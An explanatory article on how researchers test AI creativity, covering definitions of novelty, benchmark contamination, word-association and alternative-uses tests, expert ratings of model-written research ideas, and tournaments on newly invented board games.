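# How to test whether an AI system is creative: new games, withheld knowledge and research discoveries

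## What a test of creativity has to rule out

Tests of machine creativity are meant to show whether an AI system can come up with its own ideas or only reuses ideas from its training data, the text, code and images its developers built it from. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which many people treat as the birth of AI, already named creativity, invention and discovery among its goals. Researchers have since asked judges to rate what systems produce, invented new games, kept areas of knowledge out of training and set systems to work on open research problems. Part of the interest is practical, because the progress of AI systems that only rework human insight could stall near the point where that insight runs out. There is no obvious reason for it to stall there if the systems can find insights themselves.

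In 2025 the blogger Taylor Lunt made up a board game called Hugs and Kisses. He reports in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* that OpenAI's language model GPT-5 won all five of its games. GPT-5 cannot have memorised how to win a game that did not exist when OpenAI trained it. But Lunt had modelled Hugs and Kisses on Connect 4, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, and a player usually has fewer than seven moves to choose from. The score therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5 had a new idea about the game, carried over what people have written about Connect 4, or simply calculated a few moves ahead.

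### New to whom, and valuable by what standard

Most researchers define creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are new and valuable. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden uses nearly those words in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), where she counts theories, jokes, houses and jet engines as "ideas".

Requiring creative products to have value rules out nonsense. Almost any random string of letters is new, as *Beyond Stochastic Parrots* (Moody, 2025) points out, but nobody would call it creative. It is harder to say what the standard of value should be. Most people would grant that someone who invents an ingenious torture device is creative, even though the device is a bad thing to have made. The philosopher Berys Gaut requires only that a product be good of its kind, so the device counts if it works well as a torture device. The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird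 would drop the value condition altogether. They cite Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, which was surely creative even though it failed because his system contained a contradiction. Games and proofs are easy to score because a game has a winner and a proof is either correct or not, but a test scored this way would have given Frege no credit for his attempt.

Boden calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl is creative even though Shakespeare had the idea first. Boden adds that an adult might reasonably withhold the credit if they had been coaxing the girl towards figures of speech and had mentioned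 one or two of the key ideas.

Psychologists want to explain P-creativity because it covers everyday thought as well as genius. It is hard to test in a language model, because the training data includes much of the internet and may contain almost any idea. Historical novelty is easier to check, and an idea that is new to history is also new to the model. But it is a much higher standard, which most people never meet.

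Some philosophers require a creative producer to act with intention, or to understand and judge what it is doing, as well as to make something new and valuable. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026), separate the creativity an observer can find in a product from the creativity of the process behind it. They argue that AI agents show some of the first kind but lack motives of their own and the ability to keep learning from experience. A performance test can show what a machine is able to come up with, which is enough for most practical questions, but it cannot settle whether the machine's process is creative.

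### Combining, exploring, transforming

Boden distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. The first is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. The second is to explore a conceptual space, her term for a style of thinking that already has its rules. Noughts and crosses is such a small space that players have already made every possible move, but chess and the sonnet still have room for new ideas. The third is to transform the space by changing or dropping one of its rules. Chemists once took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out rings. Friedrich von Kekulé changed that rule by proposing that benzene is a ring, and this opened up a whole area of chemistry.

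People who doubt that AI is creative usually have transformation in mind. Two of Boden's remarks count against making it the only standard. First, there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming, since any change of rule allows something that the old rules forbade, and somebody has to judge whether the change was deep. Second, most professional artists and scientists explore for most of their working lives. Boden says this of Mozart, and of Crick and Watson. She also recalls the AI pioneer Seymour Papert's warning against the "superhuman human fallacy", the mistake of saying that AI has failed because it cannot match the greatest human minds.

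Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that current agents combine and explore but do not transform. They count GPT-5.2's derivation of a new formula in theoretical physics as exploration, because the model spotted a pattern in a series of worked cases and generalised it. They argue that a language model picks its words from probabilities learned from human writing and so stays within what humans have already thought. They allow an exception for models that further training has pushed away from the human pattern. This exception is wide, because developers now routinely train models by rewarding correct answers, however the model reached them. Their argument about testing is stronger. To write a test for transformation, the tester would have to know beforehand which new dimension the answer should add, and finding that dimension is itself the creative act. They suspect that nobody can solve this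 problem, and that people will recognise transformation only after it has happened.

### Ideas with an origin, and ideas made of other ideas

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with his colleague Abram Demski, the AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen sorts ideas by where a mind got them, whereas Boden's scheme sorts them by their relation to what came before. He calls an idea originary if the mind that has it formed it for itself, even if others had it before, and non-originary if, for example, the mind copied it. He thinks a child, for instance, works out the concept of a chair largely alone, rather than copying it from adults, and afterwards attaches the word "chair" to it. He says that language models do not learn this way, and that people who ask whether general AI is close are really asking about the ability to do so.

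A commenter takes the opposing view in a reply to Benson-Tilsen under his earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. The commenter argues that creativity is mostly combining concepts. Very clever people do this faster, hold more complexity in mind, have better building blocks (some of them useful for making more), and find the block that fits more quickly. The commenter thinks that nothing else is needed and that language models already have most of these tools, though they are poor at noticing when they are acting by rote and at sticking to a long plan.

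The two sides disagree about whether some concepts are more than combinations of older ones. Benson-Tilsen contrasts "red and smaller than a microwave", which anyone can put together on the spot, with angular momentum, which he calls a "new thing under the sun". Someone who thinks new concepts are always combinations can reply that angular momentum is one too, a particular product of position and momentum, and that the achievement was seeing that this product was worth naming.

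Benson-Tilsen also does not accept just any novelty. He points out that a short script could print thousands of mathematical definitions by filling in a template, and that a few would probably be both new and useful, but this would not impress him. He wants the system to show understanding by finding fresh instances of an idea, reshaping it under new constraints and working out what follows from it. He admits that this is hard to test. His view has also changed slightly, and he now finds it plausible that AI systems will form some concepts in an originary way, though only in a partial or impoverished form.

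Demski leaves the definition alone and asks how far one can get without originary ideas. He imagines the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from some combination of things people already know, and then adds whatever a system could infer from patterns in the data. Some evidence supports the second step. Researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and it could sometimes write out the function's code. Much of what a system could reach in these two ways would be new to history and valuable, whatever its origin. Demski conceded that the models he had tried often struggled as soon as a question departed from the textbook, but he did not think the weakness was fundamental.

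The disagreement affects how to read a test. If originary ideas are a separate thing, a good test should exclude every reused insight and examine what the system can still produce. If all creativity is combination, no such test is possible, because a solver with no insights to reuse could not begin. A tester could then at most measure how distant the combined ideas were from each other and check that the system itself combined them.

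### Solving a hard problem without a new insight

Lunt describes the problem of inference in *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*, also from 2025. Some problems are hard because the number of possibilities grows very quickly. He estimates that there are at least 10<sup>120</sup> possible games of chess, and about 10<sup>40</sup> without obvious blunders, which is still too many to search. Players use what he calls critical insights to decide which moves deserve attention. These are patterns such as the fork, in which one piece threatens two others at once.

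Suppose now that a system solves a problem of this sort. Lunt lists three ways in which it could have done so without finding any insight itself:

- The problem was easy after all, and plain step-by-step calculation was enough.
- The system had memorised the answer.
- It had met many similar problems and reused the insights that made those manageable.

The system discovered something only if all three are false. The last is the hardest to exclude. Lunt gives the example of a puzzle that looks unique to its inventor but has the same structure as one that somebody solved twenty years ago on a Turkish website. He adds that no class of problems always requires discovery, because one solver may have to discover a solution that another can recall. To know which happened, a tester must either look inside the model, which is very hard, or know beforehand what the model knew, which is also hard.

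A test also has to rule out help, which is the point of Boden's caveat about the girl and the sleeve. Franceschelli and Musolesi note a strong correlation between how creative a prompt is and how creative the model's output is, so the idea may belong to whoever wrote the prompt. The test also has to rule out luck combined with selection. If a system makes ten thousand attempts and a person picks out the good one, as could happen with the script that prints definitions, much of the judgement was the person's.

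### Shallow and deep thinking in Go

Lunt calls the use of existing insights shallow thinking and the laborious search for new ones deep thinking. A long and careful chain of reasoning is still shallow if it only applies insights the reasoner already had. His example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained entirely by having it play against itself, as described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017).

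AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves in Go, with no human games to imitate. Its neural network took a board position as input and produced a set of promising moves and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, a search guided by the network followed 1,600 lines of play and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network so that its move choices came closer to the results of the search and its estimates closer to the actual outcomes. The improved network made the next search stronger. After 4.9 million games in about three days, AlphaGo Zero had rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and it went on to favor variations that no professional had known.

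Lunt contrasts that training with the finished player, which mostly applies what training found. But the finished player also depends heavily on the search it runs during each game. Silver and colleagues also tested a larger version of the network with the search switched off, and its rating was 3,055, against 5,185 with the search on. On their scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins three games in four. However, the finished player keeps nothing from its search once a game is over, and it starts the next one from the same network. The useful part of Lunt's distinction is therefore whether a system keeps what it finds and builds on it.

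A language model could in principle do this by writing notes to itself. It would need a harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports a test in which three leading models were given such a harness, the rules of an obscure card-based game and up to thirty attempts. The models showed very little sign of learning from one attempt to the next. This fits Lunt's view that models play with the insights they already have, though they might have learned more with a different harness. Lunt's list of explanations does not depend on his broader 2025 verdict that language models were "basically incapable" of deep thinking, which predates results such as the GPT-5.2 formula and is a poor guide to current systems.

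Go also shows that creativity differs from generality, the ability to handle kinds of tasks a system was not prepared for. AlphaGo Zero found corner sequences that had never been played before and that helped it win, yet it could play nothing except Go. Another system could be general without being creative, handling one unfamiliar task after another by applying familiar ideas sensibly. A win at a new game may be evidence of either ability, and people who argue over such wins often have different abilities in mind.

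### What "not in the training data" means

Testers try to rule out memory by using held-out items, which are problems meant to be kept out of a system's training data. This fails when there is contamination, meaning that the training data contains the test items or close variants of them. Developers run filters to remove these overlaps, mostly by searching for matching text strings.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined how well that works in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data, for examples that match a test problem in substance but are worded differently. They also counted examples that supplied the insight needed to solve the test problem, which is a measurable form of Lunt's third explanation. They found at least one match for 76% of the items in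 CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. This was a low estimate because they searched only 1% of the data from the first and largest stage of training. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

Their training experiments show that holding out single items does not protect a test if a model can learn the same tricks from the remaining items. They trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by as much on the other half, which the model had not seen. Accuracy did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, but this comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those from the start. A tester can also hold out a whole domain,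 at much greater expense.

A task is out of distribution when it is unlike the data that developers used to train the system. This is a matter of degree, and outsiders can rarely tell how much a task differs from a commercial model's training data. Epoch AI says the limits of the training data have become harder to identify as companies spend billions of dollars acquiring more. Hugs and Kisses, though a new game, was not very different from Connect 4.

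Any test of creativity therefore has to be judged on two things. The first is whether something else could explain a pass, such as an easy task, a remembered answer, a borrowed insight, a helpful prompt or a lucky draw. The second is lead time, the time between the test's first positive result and the moment when the tested ability has serious consequences. Benson-Tilsen has said that he would think general AI substantially nearer if a model produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needed them. Few people would dispute such a pass, but it would give little lead time because the model would already be doing a scientist's work.

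## Rating the originality of what a system produces

In the easiest tests to run, testers ask a system for a list of words, a story or a research proposal, and then rate how original the answer is. They can do this with any model that writes English, even one that is far from able to do a scientist's work. Interpreting a high rating is much harder than running the test.

### Naming unrelated words

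Psychologists call the ability to come up with many different answers to an open question divergent thinking. One popular test, the Divergent Association Task (DAT), asks people to name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, gave it to 8,914 people to test the theory that creative people have ideas that differ more from each other.

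A program does the scoring. It relies on GloVe, a table that gives each word a vector (a list of numbers) according to which other words appear near it in a huge collection of web pages. Words that keep similar company have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the words are unrelated, so one minus the cosine serves as a distance. The DAT score is the average distance over all pairs of words, multiplied by 100:

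DAT = 100 × 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(*w<sub>i</sub>*, *w<sub>j</sub>*))

The sum runs over every pair of words. The program normally takes only the first seven valid nouns, so the number of words, *n*, is usually seven, which gives 21 pairs.

Suppose someone writes only "cat", "dog" and "thimble". The cosines (made up for this example) are 0.80 for cat and dog, 0.10 for cat and thimble, and 0.15 for dog and thimble. The distances are 0.20, 0.90 and 0.85. Their average is 0.65, so the score is 65. If the person replaces "dog" with "justice", which has a cosine of 0.05 with each of the remaining words, the distances become 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, and the score rises to 93.

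*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any model. Newer models have probably overtaken that half. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored highest of about 55 models, with 91.7. The 26,585 people in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) averaged 80.9 with a standard deviation of 6.6, so GPT-5.4 scored more than one and a half standard deviations above the human mean, though the prompts and scoring differed a little between the two studies. Zhuo and colleagues also compared 35 models of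 very different sizes and found that larger models scored higher, but that the gains shrank with size.

However, a high score doesn't require creativity. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, found that no family of models beat lists of nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database. They replaced GloVe with another set of vectors because GloVe tends to exaggerate the distance of rare words. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that picks words by their distance from each other, and it scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for models.

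The DAT has no standard of value, since it accepts any valid noun. Nakajima and colleagues therefore proposed a conditional version in which every noun must also relate to a cue word. For the cue "rock", a model might answer "guitar", "cliff" and "cradle". Random lists fail this version because their words have nothing to do with the cue. Smaller models generally did better on it than larger ones, which stayed closer to the cue.

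The conditional version fits the definition of creativity better but seems less useful. Schapiro and colleagues compared each test with seven benchmarks of creative work. Scores on the conditional version barely predicted how well a model did at creative writing. Scores on the plain DAT correlated with all three writing benchmarks, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.76, even after the researchers controlled for the models' general ability.

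This is the best argument for the DAT. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues add that models scored lower when asked for any ten words, so the models are at least responding to the instruction to make the words different. In a McGill University press release, which Medical Xpress republished as *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021), Jay Olson, one of the test's inventors, said it measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

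### Uses for a brick

The Alternative Uses Test asks for as many uses as possible for an everyday object, such as a brick. Building a house is an ordinary answer and using the brick as a paperweight is a more creative one. Raters usually look at four things:

- Fluency is the number of ideas.
- Flexibility is the number of different kinds of idea. A paperweight and a doorstop both exploit the brick's weight, whereas grinding it up for pigment does not.
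- Elaboration is the amount of detail.
- Originality is how unusual the ideas are.

Originality is the hardest of these to score. According to *The Role of Semantic Associations as a Metacognitive Cue*, some researchers ask experts to rate it, some ask laypeople, and some use norms, which are standard tables for grading answers. With norms, an answer counts as new if few earlier participants gave it, a much lower standard than requiring that nobody has ever thought of it. Some scoring schemes also rate usefulness. Programs can now do much of the scoring. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reports that scores from a language model trained for this task had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings.

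The same paper describes comparisons between people and models as contradictory, with some studies putting people ahead and others models. A 2025 replication, *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, suggests one reason. The researchers first repeated an earlier contest between people and chatbots, then reran it with instructions and a time allowance that they thought fairer to people. The chatbots had the higher average both times. When the researchers compared only the best answers, the chatbots led under the original conditions but had no significant lead under the new ones. The best answer is arguably the one that matters, because an inventor needs only one good idea.

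Another problem is that psychologists have used the test for decades, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues warn that chatbots may be drawing on their memory of test materials that are online. Even in people, it is unclear how closely test scores are related to creative achievement. Schapiro and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that put the correlation at 0.17 and 0.22, though other researchers report moderate to large correlations.

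### New compared with what?

Another approach is to compare a model's text with what people have already written. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models eight creativity tasks, one of which, the Creativity Index, uses this approach. The tester picks a minimum length, say five words, and searches a large body of existing text for every run of at least that many words in the model's story. Words inside a matching run count as reused, and the rest count as unique. If a sentence of twenty words contains one matching run of eight words and another of five, then seven of its words are unique, or 35%.

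One way to rate a text's originality is to measure how much of it someone could piece together from existing text. This measures only wording, so a tired plot in fresh words scores well, and random words would score perfectly. Contamination filters miss reworded test problems for the same reason. The score also depends on how much text the tester can search, and commercial developers don't publish their training data.

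Two of the other tasks avoid some of these problems by also judging whether the output has value. In NeoCoder, a model has to solve a programming problem without certain common techniques, such as a "while" loop. The program must work, and it counts as new if it uses a method absent from a set of human solutions. Creative Math does the same for mathematics problems. Nonsense can't pass these tests, but a solution may count as new only because the testers never came across it.

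Hou and colleagues found that their measures of novelty hardly agreed with each other. The correlation between surprise in short stories and novelty in NeoCoder was −0.25. They see this as a reason to use many measures, since each compares the output with something different. Whether one model is rated "more original" than another therefore also depends heavily on which comparison the tester chose.

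### One answer and a thousand answers

In one part of their study, Schapiro and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the DAT forty times, and "quasar" appeared in 39 of the lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put "justice" in all forty of its lists. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had found the same repetition in the older GPT-4-turbo, which used "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists. The most common word among their human participants was "car", at 1.4%.

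A list that contains "quasar" may well seem original to someone who reads only that list, even if the word appears in many others. A test that scores each list separately misses this repetition and gives the word as much credit the fortieth time as the first. To measure diversity, researchers collect many answers to one request, turn each answer into a vector and calculate the average similarity between the vectors. None of the word tests that Schapiro and colleagues examined predicted this kind of diversity.

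Training may be part of the cause. Schapiro and colleagues compared five base models, which are trained only to continue text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The further training raised the average DAT score from 77.4 to 81.4, but the average number of different words a model used across forty lists fell from 296 to 97.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' answers are to the kinds of requests people ordinarily make. Each of 25 models answered 100 open-ended requests, based on real conversations with chatbots, fifty times per request. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. One request was for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller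 cluster of answers was about weaving.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that these figures are less striking than they look. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look alike even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Time was one of the most uniform of the twelve topics they tested. In their own sample of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% used the river metaphor. Some answers offered several metaphors, so a sculptor still appeared in 18.4% and a pickpocket in 16.4%, along with many rarer images. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

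Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but point out that nobody had collected human answers to the same requests. The word lists do have a human baseline, and the gap is enormous. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each human list came from a different person while one model wrote all forty of its lists. A fair test would ask one person the same question forty times and erase their memory after each answer, which is impossible. A physicist who found the same new theory every time would still be creative. Repetition is therefore better evidence about what happens when millions of people take their ideas from a few models than about whether one model can have a new idea, although it does make it more likely that a model is reciting a stock answer.

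The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, argues that developers neglect variety in what models write because almost no benchmarks penalise its loss. He proposes dozens of automatic tests. In one, a model free-associates and is scored on how many different words it produces and how long it takes to repeat one. In another, based on the game of telephone, a model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, and repeats the process with the new summary. The tester counts the rounds until two successive stories are identical.

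His most promising proposal uses Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that seem impossible to know, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. The tester collects many attempts, discards any that are off by more than a factor of a hundred, and measures how much the rest vary. Unlike free association, this test would not reward random output, because a random method would rarely land near the right number.

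### Research ideas before and after the work

Expert judgement is the usual standard for creative work that no program can score. In the consensual assessment technique, several experts rate each piece independently, and researchers use their combined ratings to measure its creativity.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked experts to rate research proposals in natural language processing. Forty-nine researchers wrote proposals, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others on the same seven topics. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent looked up relevant papers, produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Seventy-nine researchers then reviewed proposals without knowing which ones the agent had written. They rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the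 human ones and slightly less feasible.

The reviewers here counted an idea as novel if it was new to them, though they know only part of what exists, and they had to guess how well it would work. To test how well the ideas worked in practice, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry them out. Each researcher chose preferred topics and then received an idea at random, without learning its source. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and they handed in their code and a paper of at least four pages. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know the source of each idea, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

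The table gives the average scores, out of 10, for the same 43 ideas before and after the work.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores, going from well ahead to slightly behind. They may not really have ended up worse, though. The human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality if every review counts as a separate data point, but none of the final differences is significant if every idea counts once. The second calculation is safer because reviews of the same project are not independent.

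Si and colleagues looked for explanations of the result. The researchers who carried out the ideas had made about three changes to each, with little difference between the two groups of ideas. Six of the model's proposals had included studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. For at least one of the six, the planned study had been a major reason for the first reviewers' excitement. Leaving those six out did not change the result. The main difference was that the second group of reviewers could see whether a method had worked, while the first had often assumed it would and said how exciting that would be. The second group also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs.

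The fall in novelty matters most for a test of creativity. Carrying out an idea does not make it less new, so the first reviewers had probably given the model's proposals credit for novelty that a closer look did not support. Similar work published in the meantime is an unlikely explanation, because it would have lowered the scores of the human ideas too, and they lost only 0.01. The agent chose its ideas through a tournament between written proposals, which may have contributed because it favours proposals that look good on paper.

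The study covered only ideas about new ways of prompting language models, its 43 projects are a small sample, and it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind the models of late 2026. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how good current models' ideas are. The finding about judges is more durable, because it concerns what experts can tell from a proposal. Ratings given before the projects were carried out correlated only weakly with ratings given afterward, and the correlation was negative for the excitement of the model's ideas.

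### When a model is the judge

Experts are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Hou and colleagues did this for five of their eight tasks, but first checked each judge against human raters. They left out one rater at a time and tested whether the model agreed with the others at least about as well as that rater did. Every judge they kept passed, although the samples were small and the raters were mostly computer scientists.

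A model judge that agrees with people on average may still judge unusual work poorly. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that model judges matched people less well on answers that people disagreed about. People may often disagree about unusual work. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews of papers put too much weight on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews.

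A judge may also share the habits of the model it is judging if both learned from similar text. It may then find the model's stock phrases apt and miss how common they are. Choosing a judge from a different company would help only somewhat, because models from different companies are so similar. Testers can reduce this problem by showing the judge many answers at once, or by using measures that need no judge, such as whether a program runs.

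### Tests made for people

Even a perfectly scored test may measure different things in people and machines. Schapiro and colleagues give the example of the digit span test, in which a person repeats a string of numbers from memory. It is a reasonable part of a human intelligence test because people's working memory is limited, but we would learn almost nothing by giving it to a computer.

The Remote Associates Test asks for the one word that connects three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "swiss" and "cake". Models' scores on this test correlated with their creative writing, but the correlation largely disappeared once Schapiro and colleagues controlled for general ability, so the test was mostly identifying the more capable models.

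Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues reply that they compare performance and do not assume that models reach their answers as people do. Gwern doubts that human scores are a useful baseline for models, but thinks researchers can still use tests made for people to compare one model with another.

Anyone who wants early warning of machines that do original research needs comparisons between models, and the evidence from those is thin. Schapiro and colleagues found that none of the tests they examined predicted scores on LiveIdeaBench, a benchmark of scientific ideas, once they had allowed for general ability. With only 20 to 22 models to compare, they could have detected a strong link but not a weak one. LiveIdeaBench also relies on a panel of language models to rate ideas that nobody has carried out.

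## Playing newly made games

Games such as chess appeal to researchers who distrust ratings of creativity, because the rules determine who has won. If the game is also newly made, a system cannot have memorised a published strategy for it, and people can play it too, with no more experience of it than the system has.

In such a test, an idea has value if it helps the player win. Its novelty is harder to judge. Any good strategy for a newly invented game is new to history, but a player may find it by applying advice that works in many other games, such as keeping as many moves open as possible. A win at a new game is therefore better evidence of generality than of creativity.

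### General game playing

Researchers were building programs to play unfamiliar games long before language models existed. This field is called general game playing, and *Regular Games* (2025) traces it to the belief that an intelligent agent should be able to play any game, not just the one it was designed for. In 1992 Barney Pell introduced Metagamer, which could play chess-like games from a description of their rules. *Learning to Play* (2026) counts his work among the earliest to generate games automatically.

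Michael Genesereth of Stanford University did much to shape the field of general game playing. In its competitions, the organisers write each game's rules in a formal language and reveal them only when the match begins. The competing programs, which run on ordinary laptops, can use the rules to simulate the game and look ahead from the first move, but they have to work out for themselves which positions are good.

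The better-known AlphaZero is less general. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) through self-play, that is, by playing against copies of itself. It needs the rules before training starts, so it cannot play a game it has only just been given. Its designers also had to specify the format of its network's input and output by hand, whereas a general game player derives both from the rules.

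Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a "Gardner test" for language models, named after Martin Gardner, who wrote in the magazine about odd variants of noughts and crosses. In one, the first player to make three in a row loses. The model would get the rules in plain English, only at the start, and would fail if it broke any of them. Most testers of language models are more lenient and give the model a list of legal moves at every turn.

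Lehrach and colleagues (2026) combined the old approach with the new one in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. They had a language model translate each game into program code, which a conventional planning program then used to search for good moves. The agent did at least as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had made up. Since the planner does most of the calculating, a win by this agent is weak evidence that the language model had an idea about strategy.

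### A proposal for three board games

A reader of Lunt's *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking* suggested a cheap version of the test in a comment. The tester would make up three simple board games and hold a tournament between several language models, given the rules in the prompt, and some people who had never heard of the games. Each player would get an Elo rating, as in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. The tester would average the ratings over the three games and repeat the tournament every year with the same games and new people.

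The commenter also expected GPT-3 and GPT-4 to be more or less unable to play, and GPT-5 to make mostly legal moves but do worse than the average person. If all the models were about equally terrible, or if GPT-4 was almost as good as GPT-5, the commenter would expect advanced AI to take longer to arrive.

Reusing the games makes it easier to compare results from one year to the next, but only if the tester keeps the games secret. Otherwise later models may learn them in training, and any apparent progress may be due to contamination. Another commenter worried that board games would reward warlike skills and suggested puzzles instead.

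### Lunt's tournament

Lunt ran a larger experiment of this kind in 2025 and described it in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*. He paired three classic games with related games he invented: chess with Fantastical Chess, Go on a small 9×9 board with Shove, and Connect 4 with Hugs and Kisses. He wanted each new game to be about as complex as the classic one, but different enough that someone good at one would not automatically be good at the other.

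The six players were four OpenAI models released between June 2023 and August 2025, a program that picked legal moves at random, and a team of five of Lunt's friends and family. The team divided up its matches so that no one on it played the same game twice. Every player faced every other player once at each game, for 15 matches per game and 90 in all. A win earned one point and a draw half a point.

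| Player | Total | Chess | Fantastical Chess (new) | Go, 9×9 | Shove (new) | Connect 4 | Hugs and Kisses (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Humans | 23.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Random moves | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

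GPT-5 came first with 27 of a possible 30 points, and the humans came second with 23.5. The humans won all their matches at chess and Go, including those against GPT-5. GPT-5 won all its matches at Shove, Connect 4 and Hugs and Kisses.

Lunt also converted the results into ratings. He used the Bradley–Terry model, in which each player *i* has a strength *θ<sub>i</sub>* and beats player *j* with this probability:

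P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ<sub>i</sub>* − *θ<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>)

He then reported 1500 + 400*θ* for each player. These numbers look like chess ratings but are more spread out, so a 400-point lead, which means odds of 10 to 1 in chess, means only about 2.7 to 1 on Lunt's scale. Over all six games, GPT-5 had 2,360 and the humans 2,058. Under the rating model, GPT-5 would therefore beat them about 68% of the time. The ratings for single games mean very little. GPT-5 won every match of Shove, and a player who does that has no finite best-fitting rating, so its rating of 3,339 depends on a setting Lunt used to keep the numbers within bounds.

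Lunt had made three predictions based on his view that language models had become much better at shallow thinking but hardly any better at deep thinking.

He predicted that the models would differ less at complex games than at simple ones, because calculation alone doesn't get a player far in a complex game. He found mild support for this. The models' scores ranged from 2.5 to 8 at the two chess games together, compared with 3 to 10 at the two simplest games. But the trend wasn't steady, because the scores varied most, from 0 to 9, at Go and Shove, which he placed in the middle in complexity.

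His prediction that models would do worse against people at complex games held up better. GPT-5 beat the humans 10 to 5 at the simple games, but lost 9.5 to 8 at the chess games and tied 9 to 9 on Go and Shove. Lunt's players found the models' moves at the complex games comical. GPT-4.1 once lost its queen to a king that was its opponent's only remaining piece.

Lunt also expected the models to do worse at the new games, since they might have memorised strategies for the classic ones, but the four models' combined score rose from 28 points on the classic games to 30.5 on the new ones. GPT-5's score rose from 13 to 14. The humans dropped from 14 to 9.5, and they lost three of those 4.5 points at Hugs and Kisses, a simple game at which the random player outscored them. The points at each game always add up to 15, so any points the humans lost went to other players. The models may have scored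 higher on the new games because they played them well or because the humans played them badly.

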